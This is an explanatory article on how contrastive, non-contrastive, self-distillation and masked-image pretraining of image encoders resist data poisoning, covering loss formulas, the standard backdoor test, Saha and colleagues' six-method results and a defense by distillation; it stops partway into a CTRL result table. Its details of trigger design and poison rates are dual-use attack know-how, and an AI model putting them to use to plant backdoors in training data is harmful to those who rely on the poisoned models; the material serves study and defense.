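# How vulnerable contrastive, non-contrastive, self-distillation and masked-image pretraining are to data poisoning

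## Four ways to pretrain on unlabeled images, and how poisoning is measured

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. In image recognition, the target is often the encoder, the network that turns an image into a vector of numbers called features. Engineers usually train an encoder once, on a very large set of images, and reuse it for many tasks. For each new task, they can then train a small classifier on the features using a few labeled examples.

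This first stage, pretraining, does not require labels. The network learns from the images themselves, either by giving two altered copies of an image matching features or by filling in hidden parts of an image. Because no one has to label the images, very large datasets become practical. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, pretrained encoders on about 940 million public Instagram images, which they describe as relatively uncurated.

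Nobody inspects such large image collections by hand. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) points out that doing so would cost about as much as labeling the images, an expense this kind of pretraining avoids. An attacker can therefore post altered images on public websites and wait for a data-collection script to pick some of them up. The attacker has no control over the training and doesn't need to know the architecture or its settings. When Saha and colleagues tried this with 0.5% of the training images altered, MoCo v2 and BYOL, which both compare two copies of an image, were much more vulnerable than MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image. The test also differed between the methods in other ways, so the reason for the gap remained unclear.

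### Methods that compare two views

Contrastive, non-contrastive and self-distillation methods all create two "views" of an image by applying random changes such as crops, color shifts and blur, then train an encoder to produce matching features for both. An encoder can match them perfectly by returning the same vector for every image, but then its features can't distinguish one image from another. Researchers call this collapse, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

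Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also pushing the features of different images apart. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two views of each, $2N$ views in all. The encoder turns each view into features, and a small additional network, the projection head, turns the features into a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

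$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\cos(a,b)$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and $k$ runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss falls when the two views of one image become more alike, and rises when view $i$ becomes more like a view of any other image. Views of other images are called negatives, and a batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 of them for every matching pair. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

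SimCLR needs large batches because all its negatives come from the current batch. MoCo, the method of He and colleagues in their 2019 paper, keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches instead. Its loss has the same form, which the literature calls InfoNCE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MoCo}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k_+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{K} \exp(q \cdot k_n/\tau)}$$

The vector $q$ (the query) comes from one view, $k_+$ (the matching key) from the other view of the same image, and $k_1$ to $k_K$ are the keys of other images, which the queue supplies. All vectors have length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine. A second encoder computes the keys. Its weights $\theta_k$ receive no gradient and follow those of the query encoder, $\theta_q$, as a slow average:

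$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

With the default momentum $m = 0.999$, this second network, the momentum encoder, changes only slightly at each step, so keys from different batches stay comparable. Each new batch of keys replaces the oldest one in the queue.

Negatives matter for poisoning because a batch or queue can contain several poisoned images. The contrastive loss then pushes those images apart even though they share the same trigger, the pattern the attacker added.

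Non-contrastive methods have no such term. In BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) presented in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, an "online" network processes one view and a "target" network the other. The online side has an extra part, the predictor, which tries to predict the target network's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BYOL}} = 2 - 2\cos\big(p_1, \mathrm{sg}(z'_2)\big)$$

Here $p_1$ is the predictor's output for the first view, and $z'_2$ is the target network's projection of the second view. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats $z'_2$ as a constant, so the gradient step updates only the online network. BYOL then swaps the two views, computes the loss again, and adds the two losses. The target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online weights, as in MoCo, with a momentum that rises from 0.996 to 1 during training.

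SimSiam drops the slow average and sends both views through one encoder with the same weights. The loss of Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimSiam}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(p_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(p_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the encoder's projections of the two views and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the predictor's outputs for them. The lowest possible value is $-1$. Chen and He also tested what keeps this from collapsing. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes, SimSiam's features supported a simple classifier with 67.7% accuracy. Without the stopped gradient the accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance, and the outputs had collapsed to a constant. Removing the predictor also led to collapse.

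### Self-distillation

DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), takes its inspiration from BYOL but compares probability distributions instead of directions. A student network and a teacher network have the same architecture, and neither has a predictor. Each produces a list of output values for a view, which a softmax converts into probabilities:

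$$P_s(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp(g_s(x)^{(i)}/\tau_s)}{\sum_j \exp(g_s(x)^{(j)}/\tau_s)}, \qquad P_t(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp((g_t(x)^{(i)} - c^{(i)})/\tau_t)}{\sum_j \exp((g_t(x)^{(j)} - c^{(j)})/\tau_t)}$$

Here $x$ is a view, $g_s(x)^{(i)}$ and $g_t(x)^{(i)}$ are the $i$-th output values of the student and teacher, $j$ runs over all output values, and $\tau_s$ and $\tau_t$ are the student and teacher temperatures. The vector $c$ is a running average of the teacher's outputs over recent batches. The probabilities refer to categories that the networks form during training and that have no human meaning.

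Two operations on the teacher prevent collapse. Centering, which subtracts $c$, stops a single output from dominating for every image, but alone it would push the probabilities toward a uniform distribution. Sharpening counters this with a low teacher temperature, which concentrates the probability on a few outputs. Caron and colleagues set $\tau_s$ to 0.1 and raise $\tau_t$ from 0.04 to 0.07 early in training. The teacher's weights are again a slow average of the student's.

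DINO also uses more than two views. Its multi-crop scheme produces two large "global" crops and several small "local" ones. The student processes every crop and the teacher only the global ones, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{u \in G} \; \sum_{v \in V \setminus \{u\}} H\big(P_t(u), P_s(v)\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a^{(i)} \log b^{(i)}$$

where $V$ is the set of all crops of one image and $G$ the set of its two global crops. The teacher processes crop $u$, the student a different crop $v$, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) puts the default number of local crops at eight. The sum then has 18 terms, and in 16 of them the student must match the teacher's output for a large part of the picture from a small piece of it.

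Its successor, DINOv2, combines self-distillation with masking. It keeps DINO's loss and adds a second one that trains the student to match the teacher's features at image patches hidden from the student. A result for DINOv2 therefore does not necessarily hold for DINO.

### Masked-image modeling

Masked autoencoders (MAE), the method that He, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, work on one view at a time. The program divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and removes 75% of them at random, which leaves 49. The encoder processes only these 49. A small second network, the decoder, receives the encoded patches together with placeholders for the missing ones and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches:

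$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{p \in M} \frac{1}{d}\, \lVert \hat{x}_p - x_p \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden patches and $|M|$ is their number, 147 in this case. The vector $x_p$ holds the true pixel values of patch $p$, $\hat{x}_p$ holds the decoder's prediction, and $d$ is the number of values in a patch, which is 768 (16 × 16 pixels in three colors). Visible patches do not count toward the loss. After pretraining, engineers discard the decoder and feed the encoder complete images.

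This formula doesn't compare two pictures or two versions of one picture, so a trigger enters the training differently. A square trigger 50 pixels wide, at its original size, usually touches 16 patches. On average, about 12 of these are hidden, and the network must reconstruct the parts of the trigger they contain. About four remain visible, and the network can use them to help with the reconstruction.

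Other masked-image methods differ from MAE in the details. SimMIM, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), hides larger patches, for example 32 pixels wide, and predicts the raw pixels with a single linear layer. According to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022), SimMIM also measures absolute error instead of squared error, and its encoder receives the visible patches along with placeholders for the hidden ones. BEiT predicts discrete codes for the hidden patches instead of pixels.

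### What happens to an image before training

The objectives come with different image changes, which determine how much of a trigger reaches the network and in what colors. The table below includes two kinds of architecture: ResNets, which are convolutional networks that pass small filters over the whole image, and Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another. The table lists the original methods' settings, but poisoning experiments often use later versions, such as MoCo v2 and MoCo v3, or smaller networks.

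| Method | Crops | Color changes and blur | Masking | Usual architecture | Compares views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR (contrastive) | One crop per view, 8–100% of the image area; flip in half of cases | Color jitter (80% of views), grayscale (20%), blur (50%) | None | ResNet-50 | Yes, and pushes different images apart |
| MoCo, first version (contrastive) | One crop per view from a randomly resized image; random flip | Color jitter, random grayscale | None | ResNet-50 | Yes, and pushes different images apart |
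| BYOL (non-contrastive) | As SimCLR | As SimCLR, plus solarization | None | ResNet-50 | Yes |
| DINO (self-distillation) | Two large crops and several small ones | Color jitter, blur, solarization, as in BYOL | None | ViT; also ResNet-50 | Yes, across all crops |
| MAE (masked-image modeling) | One crop of random size | None by default | 75% of patches | ViT | No |

Solarization inverts the brighter tones of an image. SimSiam, like BYOL, compares two random augmentations and uses a ResNet-50 by default.

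These augmentation choices are hard to swap between families. Chen and colleagues found that SimCLR needs strong color changes, probably because crops of one photograph have similar colors and the network could otherwise match them by color alone. BYOL loses much less accuracy than SimCLR when random crops are the only augmentation, according to Grill and colleagues. By contrast, in the 2021 experiments of He and colleagues, adding color jitter to random crops lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on MAE's features from 73.5% to 71.9%. Giving every method the same augmentations will therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

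### Three aims of poisoning

An attacker who can alter pretraining images may want one of three things:

- A backdoor: the model classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's chosen class, the target category, whenever an image carries the trigger.
- The misclassification of one chosen input: a particular photograph receives the wrong class, without any trigger on it at test time.
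- A general loss of accuracy: the encoder's features become less useful for every class.

Each aim needs its own measure of success. A routine accuracy check on ordinary images will show a loss of accuracy, but it will miss an effective backdoor, which leaves that accuracy almost unchanged.

The aims can also overlap. Saha and colleagues pasted a trigger on a random 5% of the training images, from all classes, and pretrained MoCo v2 on the result. Average accuracy on triggered test images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for an encoder trained on clean data. On ordinary images the difference was less than one point. Most published comparisons between pretraining methods concern backdoors with a single target category.

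### The standard backdoor test

Most experiments follow a four-step procedure that Saha and colleagues set out, usually on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with about 127,000 training images and 5,000 test images.

1. The experimenters choose a target category, for example Rottweilers, and paste a trigger at a random place on some of its training images. The usual trigger is a colored square of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image area. The pictures carry no labels, so there is no label to falsify.
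2. They pretrain an encoder on the whole dataset, poisoned pictures included.
3. They train a classifier on the encoder's features with a small set of clean, labeled images, typically 1% or 10% of the training set. None of these images is among the poisoned ones.
4. They test the classifier twice, on the ordinary test images and on the same images with the trigger pasted on.

The third step makes this a test of pretraining because the classifier's own training data doesn't contain the trigger. If the classifier labels a goose picture containing the trigger as a Rottweiler, the encoder must have given that picture features like those of Rottweilers.

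Experimenters run the same test on an encoder trained without poisons, because a trigger lowers even a clean model's accuracy by covering part of the image. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, a clean MoCo v2 encoder dropped from 49.9% accuracy on ordinary images to 47.0% on triggered ones. Only the change beyond that drop is due to poisoning. Results also depend on the category and the trigger, so experimenters usually average over ten category-trigger pairs.

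The poison rate is the share of all pretraining images that the attacker has altered. ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 training images per class, so poisoning half of one class means altering about 650 images, a rate of 0.5%. Poisoning the whole class gives 1%, the maximum if the attacker alters only images of the target class. The full ImageNet has ten times as many classes, so the maximum there is about 0.1%. Poison rates are therefore not directly comparable across datasets, since 0.1% is about a tenth of the target class on ImageNet-100 but all of it on the full ImageNet.

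### Counting the successes

The simplest measure is the number of false positives (FP), the test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target category. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, convert this count into an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered test images that end up in the target category. ImageNet-100 has 50 test images per class. Leaving out the target category itself, 99 classes remain, and 99 × 50 gives 4,950 possible false positives:

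$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{FP}}{4950} \times 100\%$$

So an ASR of 10% means 495 false positives, and 30% means 1,485. The denominator needs checking in each paper. If an experimenter divides by all 5,000 triggered images and also counts the 50 from the target category, the classifier that scored 10% can score up to 10.9%. This discrepancy is large for weak attacks but shrinks as attacks get stronger.

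Both the false-positive count and the ASR are usually above zero even without poisoning. A classifier that guessed at random among 100 classes would produce about 50 false positives, an ASR of 1%. Saha and colleagues' clean MoCo v2 encoder averaged 23 false positives on triggered images through ordinary mistakes. An increase to 60 or 80 would be a change, but too small to call a working backdoor.

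FP can also understate an attack. When the same team poisoned Rottweiler pictures in the full ImageNet, the model classified many triggered images as other dog breeds, such as the Doberman. The poison had moved these images close to the target class, but FP counts only those classified as Rottweiler. Accuracy on triggered images reflects such errors, but it also reflects errors caused by the trigger covering part of the picture.

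The third step of the test can be done in two ways, and the choice affects all these numbers. In a linear probe, the experimenters freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on its features. In fine-tuning, they continue to train the whole encoder on labeled images. The results can differ widely for the same method. In its inventors' tests, MAE's encoder reached 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% with fine-tuning. Saha and colleagues used linear classifiers for MoCo v2 and BYOL but fine-tuned MAE, because the linear probe did so poorly on it with few labels.

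That decision was reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it makes backdoors harder to compare. Fine-tuning on clean images changes the weights that hold the backdoor and can weaken it. Tejankar and colleagues evaluated a poisoned ViT pretrained with MoCo v3 both ways and found that fine-tuning reduced the false positives by 60%. So part of MAE's apparent resistance may come from how it was evaluated.

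### Why comparisons have to be matched

In a matched comparison, only the pretraining method differs, while the data, poisons, architecture and evaluation stay the same. The first test of MAE against two-view methods was not matched, because it used a ViT with fine-tuning for MAE and a ResNet-18 with a linear classifier for MoCo v2 and BYOL. Tejankar and colleagues name both differences as possible confounders.

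Changing the architecture alone can reverse which of two pretraining methods is more accurate on clean data. Caron and colleagues list ImageNet linear-probe accuracies for two networks of similar size. BYOL beats MoCo v2 by 74.4% to 71.1% on a ResNet-50, but in their own runs on a small ViT, MoCo v2 leads by 72.7% to 71.4%. There is no reason to assume that vulnerability rankings are more stable.

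The definition used here counts augmentations as part of the method, because practitioners would not train SimCLR without color changes or MAE with them. A matched comparison can therefore show that one complete recipe is more vulnerable than another on the same network, but not whether the loss or the augmentations are responsible. Separating their effects requires changing only one ingredient at a time within a single method.

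## The first side-by-side test of six methods, 2021–2022

Saha and colleagues ran the same backdoor attack against several methods of pretraining without labels, four in their 2021 preprint and six in the version they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2022. Only three of the six train the encoder to match two views of an image, so the results also provide evidence on whether this matching makes an encoder vulnerable.

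### The six methods and the attack

The three two-view methods were MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF (mean shift). MSF extends BYOL. It pulls the features of one view toward those of the other view, and also toward the ten vectors most similar to that other view in a memory of 128,000. Like BYOL, it does not push different images apart.

Jigsaw, RotNet and MAE train the network on tasks other than matching views. Jigsaw shuffles the tiles of a picture and trains the network to recognize which of 2,000 possible arrangements was used. RotNet turns the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. MAE hides patches of the picture and trains the network to reconstruct them. Jigsaw and RotNet are older than the two-view methods and produce much weaker features.

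The attack followed the standard procedure on ImageNet-100, with ten target categories and the trigger on half of each category's training pictures, a poison rate of 0.5%. Each category had its own trigger, a square made by enlarging a random 4 × 4 grid of colors into a blurry pattern. After pretraining, the team used 1% of the labels to train a linear classifier for five of the methods and to fine-tune the whole network for MAE.

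The table below gives averages over the ten category-trigger pairs. False positives (FP) and attack success rates (ASR) are for triggered test images.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images, clean encoder | FP, clean encoder | FP, poisoned encoder | ASR | ASR with 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% | 30 | 461 | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| BYOL | 60.0% | 32 | 1,442 | 29.1% | 37.8% |
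| MSF | 59.0% | 17 | 830 | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| Jigsaw | 19.2% | 61 | 58 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 52 | 63 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| MAE (fine-tuned) | 64.2% | 15 | 82 | 1.7% | not tested |

Saha and colleagues print slightly different clean-encoder averages, for example 23 for MoCo v2 and 13 for MAE. These match the first five pairs only, while the table averages all ten. The correction is too small to affect the comparison, but with it Jigsaw's count does not rise at all. The paper's own figures, 47 before and 58 after, suggest a small increase.

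Poisoning therefore gave all three two-view methods a working backdoor and had little effect on the false positives of the other three. MAE's false positives rose about fivefold, but from a very low starting point, and its attack success rate of 1.7% is still less than a fifth of MoCo v2's.

### What false positives miss

Accuracy on triggered images gives a second view of the damage, and for two of the methods it changes the picture.

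With 10% of the labels, a clean RotNet encoder classified 34.6% of triggered images correctly, and a poisoned one 26.6%. Saha and colleagues report in their supplement that accuracy on triggered images was 20.3% in the tabby cat experiment, but no images from other classes were misclassified as tabby cats. The poison harmed the encoder without creating the backdoor the attacker wanted. One possible cause, which the experiments don't test, is that the trigger square rotates with the image, so the network can learn to predict the rotation angle from the square and ignore everything else. Jigsaw's accuracy on triggered images fell much less, from 31.2% without poisoning to 30.5% with it.

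MSF shows the same gap in individual experiments. With Rottweiler as the target class, the poisoned MSF encoder produced only 14 false positives, about as many as the clean one, but its accuracy on triggered images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for the clean encoder. The trigger clearly affected the features, and the classifier assigned the images to wrong classes other than Rottweiler, so this experiment should not be counted as a case of resistance.

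MAE did well on both measures. Its average accuracy on triggered images was 55.0% with poisoning and 54.9% without. Two pairs, pirate ship and gas mask, lost four to five points, and the others lost less than two points or gained.

### How much the results vary between pairs

The averages hide a very wide spread. These are the false positives of the poisoned encoders for each target category, again with 1% of the labels:

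| Target category | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 | 966 | 14 | 26 |
| Tabby cat | 1,480 | 1,869 | 35 | 51 |
| Ambulance | 103 | 916 | 2,520 | 180 |
| Pickup truck | 96 | 378 | 334 | 83 |
| Laptop | 525 | 1,823 | 1,321 | 14 |
| Goose | 352 | 2,635 | 607 | 33 |
| Pirate ship | 466 | 1,045 | 1,435 | 87 |
| Gas mask | 235 | 3,682 | 1,309 | 291 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 243 | 289 | 624 | 13 |
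| American lobster | 653 | 820 | 103 | 40 |

BYOL's attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 5.8% for the vacuum cleaner to 74.4% for the gas mask, and MSF's from 0.3% to 50.9%. Almost a third of MoCo v2's false positives come from the tabby cat. Without it, MoCo v2 would average 348 false positives instead of 461.

Some differences between methods persist despite this. BYOL had more false positives than MoCo v2 in all ten pairs, and again in all ten when the classifier was trained on 10% of the labels. The choice of categories therefore can't explain the gap between these two methods, although differences in training still could. MSF was less consistent, with more false positives than MoCo v2 in seven pairs and far fewer in the other three.

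MAE did worse than MoCo v2 on the ambulance (180 false positives against 103) and the gas mask (291 against 235), even after subtracting each clean encoder's count. The attack did affect MAE, though usually only slightly. MAE's count rose in all ten pairs, which would rarely happen by chance. Jigsaw's rose in only four and RotNet's in six, about what one would expect from noise.

The gas mask gave the highest count for both BYOL and MAE but one of the lowest for MoCo v2. Each category always came with the same trigger square, so it is impossible to tell whether the category or the square caused the differences between pairs without swapping the squares.

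### More labels and more poison

Classifiers built on the two-view methods were easier to fool when they were trained with 10% of the clean labels instead of 1%. Average false positives rose from 461 to 606 for MoCo v2, from 1,442 to 1,872 for BYOL and from 830 to 1,491 for MSF. The clean labels help the classifier find the target category's region in feature space, and the triggered images are already close to it. Results for individual target categories varied much more than the averages. MSF's false positives for the goose rose from 607 to 3,379, while BYOL's for the ambulance fell from 916 to 429.

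Saha and colleagues varied the poison rate only for MoCo v2. When they put the trigger on every picture of the target category, a poison rate of 1%, there were on average 1,683 false positives, an ASR of 34.0%. At 0.5%, the average fell to 461 false positives. At 0.05%, about 65 pictures, it was almost the same as for a clean encoder. The other methods may become vulnerable at different poison rates, so the ranking at 0.5% does not show which method is safest against an attacker who can plant only a few pictures.

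The 2021 preprint had used a stronger version of the attack. Saha and colleagues poisoned the whole target category, which is 1% of the dataset (the preprint calls this a "poison injection rate" of 1.00), and trained the linear classifiers on the full labeled training set. They tested five pairs of category and trigger. MoCo v2 averaged 2,383 false positives, an ASR of 48.1%. BYOL averaged 3,292, an ASR of 66.5%, and was the more vulnerable method in four of the five pairs. The preprint's table gives BYOL's average as 2,463, but that is the mean of only three of the five results, so the early data agree with the later finding better than the table suggests.

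A test on the full ImageNet, again only with MoCo v2, used the Rottweiler as the target. Poisoning the entire class, now 0.1% of the data, raised false positives from 52 to 1,013. That is more than the 461 on ImageNet-100, but it is only 2.0% of the 49,950 possible on the full dataset. This ASR does not count images misclassified as other dog breeds.

In a variant, the team spread the same amount of poison over ten kinds of cat, poisoning a tenth of each class. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by the Egyptian cat with 1,538. An attacker can therefore link a trigger to features that several related classes share.

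### The first explanation and the experiment against it

The 2021 preprint attributed the backdoor to random cropping. Suppose a training picture shows a dog with the trigger in one corner. One crop may contain the trigger while the other contains only the dog. The loss pulls the features of the two crops together, so the encoder learns to give the trigger the features of a dog. At test time, adding the trigger to a picture of something else produces those features.

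If this account is right, methods that don't match views should resist the attack, and the Jigsaw and RotNet results seemed to confirm this. The attack should also work mainly through pairs with the trigger in exactly one view. Saha and colleagues tested this second prediction directly by training MoCo v2 so that, for each poisoned picture, one randomly chosen branch received a crop of the poisoned version and the other a crop of the clean original. The trigger could then never appear in both views.

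| Training of MoCo v2 | FP on triggered images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 23 | 47.0% |
| Ordinary attack, 0.5% of images | 461 | 42.5% |
| Trigger in one view only | 52 | 47.2% |
| Trigger in one view only, plus 0.5% random images with the trigger in both views | 47 | 47.5% |

If the one-sided pairs were enough, the third row should show a strong backdoor. Instead the attack almost disappeared.

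A shortage of one-sided pairs is an unlikely reason. Let $p$ be the probability that a random crop of a poisoned picture contains the trigger. Treating the two crops as independent, the shares of each kind of pair are:

| | Trigger in both views | In exactly one view | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | $p^2$ | $2p(1-p)$ | $(1-p)^2$ |
| One-view experiment | $0$ | $p$ | $1-p$ |

The experiment has at least half as many one-sided pairs as the ordinary attack, and more than the ordinary attack whenever $p$ is above one half. It removes all the pairs with the trigger in both views. MoCo v2 evidently needed those pairs to learn a strong backdoor in this setting.

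Pairs with the trigger in only one view may even weaken the attack. When the loss matches a triggered crop to a clean crop, the encoder can lower the loss by ignoring the trigger, just as it learns to ignore changes of color or blur. If both views contain the trigger, the encoder can lower the loss by using the trigger to match them.

Saha and colleagues therefore proposed a different explanation, that the encoder learns to detect the trigger. The square is rigid and looks nearly the same in every poisoned picture, while the dogs differ in pose, size and background. The encoder can easily match two crops that both contain the square by recognizing it. Because the square appears only in pictures of the target category, the encoder comes to associate it with that category's features.

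The untargeted experiment with MoCo v2 fits this account. Putting the trigger on random pictures from all classes lowered accuracy by about five points. The targeted attack with 1% poison lowered it more, with about a fifth as many poisoned pictures. Saha and colleagues think the encoder in the untargeted experiment could not link the trigger strongly to any one category. Their plots of the feature space also fit this account. Triggered test images from many classes lie close together and near the target category in the poisoned encoders, but are scattered in clean ones. These plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they only illustrate the effect.

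The one-view experiment leaves open the possibility that one-sided pairs might still help once the encoder has learned to detect the trigger. The last row of the results was meant to address this, since the additional random images let the encoder learn what the trigger looks like. But nearly all of those images belong to other categories, so they also teach the encoder that the trigger is unrelated to the target, and the two effects can't be separated. A cleaner test would paste the trigger after cropping, so that it always appears in both views. If the backdoor survived at full strength, the one-sided pairs would be unnecessary.

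The experiment also doesn't test the detector explanation. One could test it by giving every poisoned picture a different-looking trigger and seeing whether the attack weakens. The team ran the one-view experiment only on MoCo v2, so it doesn't show that BYOL and MSF, which lack negatives, learn their backdoors in the same way. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2023) gives a later account based on how the trigger's features become entangled with those of the target class.

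Both of Saha and colleagues' explanations still depend on matching views. The experiment changed which pairs they thought mattered, but it did not test whether a method without such pairs would be safe. The evidence on that question comes from the comparison with Jigsaw, RotNet and MAE.

### What else differed between the methods

Saha and colleagues kept each method's settings close to those in its own literature, so the individual encoders were realistic but differed in many ways besides the pretraining objective.

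| Method | Network | Pretraining epochs | Training on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | ResNet-18 | 200 | Linear classifier, 40 epochs |
| BYOL | ResNet-18 | 200 | Linear classifier, 500 epochs |
| MSF | ResNet-18 | 200 | Linear classifier, 40 epochs |
| Jigsaw | ResNet-18 | 105 | Linear classifier, 40 epochs |
| RotNet | ResNet-18 | 105 | Linear classifier |
| MAE | ViT-B | 800 | Fine-tuning of the whole network, 100 epochs |

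An epoch is one pass through the training images. ViT-B is a standard Vision Transformer, much larger than a ResNet-18.

Even MoCo v2 and BYOL, which share a network and a training length, are not closely matched. BYOL used a different optimizer, twice the batch size and a classifier trained for more than ten times as many epochs. The results with more labels show that the classifier matters, and its longer training may have added to BYOL's false positives, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ten times as many labels raised MoCo v2's false positives only to 606, far below BYOL's 1,442 with the smaller labeled set.

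The results for Jigsaw and RotNet are also hard to interpret because both methods have only about 20% accuracy on ordinary images. A backdoor makes the encoder give triggered images features similar to those of the target category. If an encoder hardly groups Rottweilers together, there may be no compact set of features for the triggered images to match. A low false-positive count could therefore reflect poor learning more than resistance to the attack.

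The 2021 preprint allows a partial check of whether low accuracy explains RotNet's low count of false positives. On ordinary images, a clean RotNet encoder reached 47.9% accuracy with all the labels, and a clean MoCo v2 encoder reached 50.3% with only 1% of them. When the team poisoned the whole category, using the same five pairs for both methods, RotNet averaged 35 false positives and MoCo v2 averaged 1,058. Low accuracy in the final classifier therefore can't explain RotNet's low count. The quality of the features might still explain it, because RotNet needed a hundred times as many labels to reach a similar accuracy.

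This objection does not apply to MAE, which had the highest clean accuracy of the six. Its result has other problems.

### Two possible reasons for MAE's low count

Saha and colleagues suggested that the attack may have been weak on MAE because MAE does not pull two augmented views together, or because fine-tuning weakened a backdoor that pretraining had created. They left the question to future work.

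The results for Jigsaw and RotNet give some support to the first reason. Neither method matches views, and neither acquired the backdoor. Both were tested with a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, so fine-tuning played no part and something about pretraining must have prevented the backdoor. But the cause could have been weak features rather than the absence of view matching, and neither method closely resembles MAE.

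The second reason is plausible because training on clean images can remove a backdoor, and the paper's own defense relies on this. In a form of distillation, the team trained a new encoder to reproduce the similarities between clean images computed by MoCo v2 encoders with 1% poison in their training data. Using a quarter of ImageNet-100 as clean data, this cut false positives from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of ImageNet-100, false positives still fell to 54, but accuracy dropped to 32.1%.

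Fine-tuning is a milder intervention than distillation because it starts from the poisoned weights, while the distilled encoder is trained from scratch on data without the trigger. MAE's fine-tuning also used only about 1,300 labeled images.

The way the team fine-tuned MAE may also have mattered. Saha and colleagues list mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels; cutmix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another; and random erasing, which covers part of a picture. These techniques discourage a network from relying on one small region, so they could reduce the influence of a pasted square even though no trigger appears in the labeled data. The team trained the linear classifiers for the other methods without these techniques, which could not have changed a frozen encoder's features anyway.

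Two more runs would have separated the explanations, one of MAE with a frozen encoder and a linear classifier, and one of MoCo v2 with fine-tuning. If MAE's count stayed low in the first run, that would point to its pretraining, while a large drop in MoCo v2's count in the second would point to fine-tuning. However, MAE performs poorly with a linear classifier on 1% of the labels, so a low count in the first run would again be hard to interpret. The models would also still have different architectures, ResNet-18 for MoCo v2 and ViT-B for MAE. Tejankar and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 by comparing MoCo v3 and MAE on the same ViT-B.

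## Contrastive against non-contrastive methods, 2022–2024

Negatives could offer some protection against poisoning, because the contrastive loss pushes poisoned pictures apart while the attacker needs triggered pictures to be close together. Saha and colleagues found more false positives for BYOL than for MoCo v2, which fits this idea, but the two methods also differed in their training.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Self-supervised Trojan Attacks*, compared one contrastive method, SimCLR, with two non-contrastive ones, BYOL and SimSiam, under much more similar conditions. That paper and its final version, *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2023), both present an attack called CTRL.

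### Three methods under similar conditions

The team trained a ResNet-18 with each of the three methods for 500 epochs, using batches of 512 images and the same random crops, flips, color changes and grayscale. The settings differed only in the learning rate, which was 0.5 for SimCLR and 0.06 for the other two, and in SimSiam's stronger penalty on large weights. After pretraining, the team froze the encoder and trained a small two-layer classifier on its features, using 50 labeled images per class.

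The researchers used three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They shrank the images in the third, ImageNet-100, to 64 × 64 pixels. The poison rate was always 1%, which equals a tenth of the target class's training images on CIFAR-10 and about all of them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

The comparison includes two triggers. One is a small square placed at random, as in Saha and colleagues' attack. The other, CTRL's own, is a frequency trigger, a faint color pattern that repeats across the whole image. The team doubled the pattern's strength for test images.

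CTRL's trigger is a repeating pattern, so almost every crop contains it, and both views of a poisoned image usually do too. This is nearly the reverse of Saha and colleagues' one-view experiment, although the kind of trigger differs. If poisoning worked only through pairs with the trigger in one view, CTRL should fail.

The table shows attack success rates (ASR). The patch results come from the 2023 version.

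| Trigger | Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
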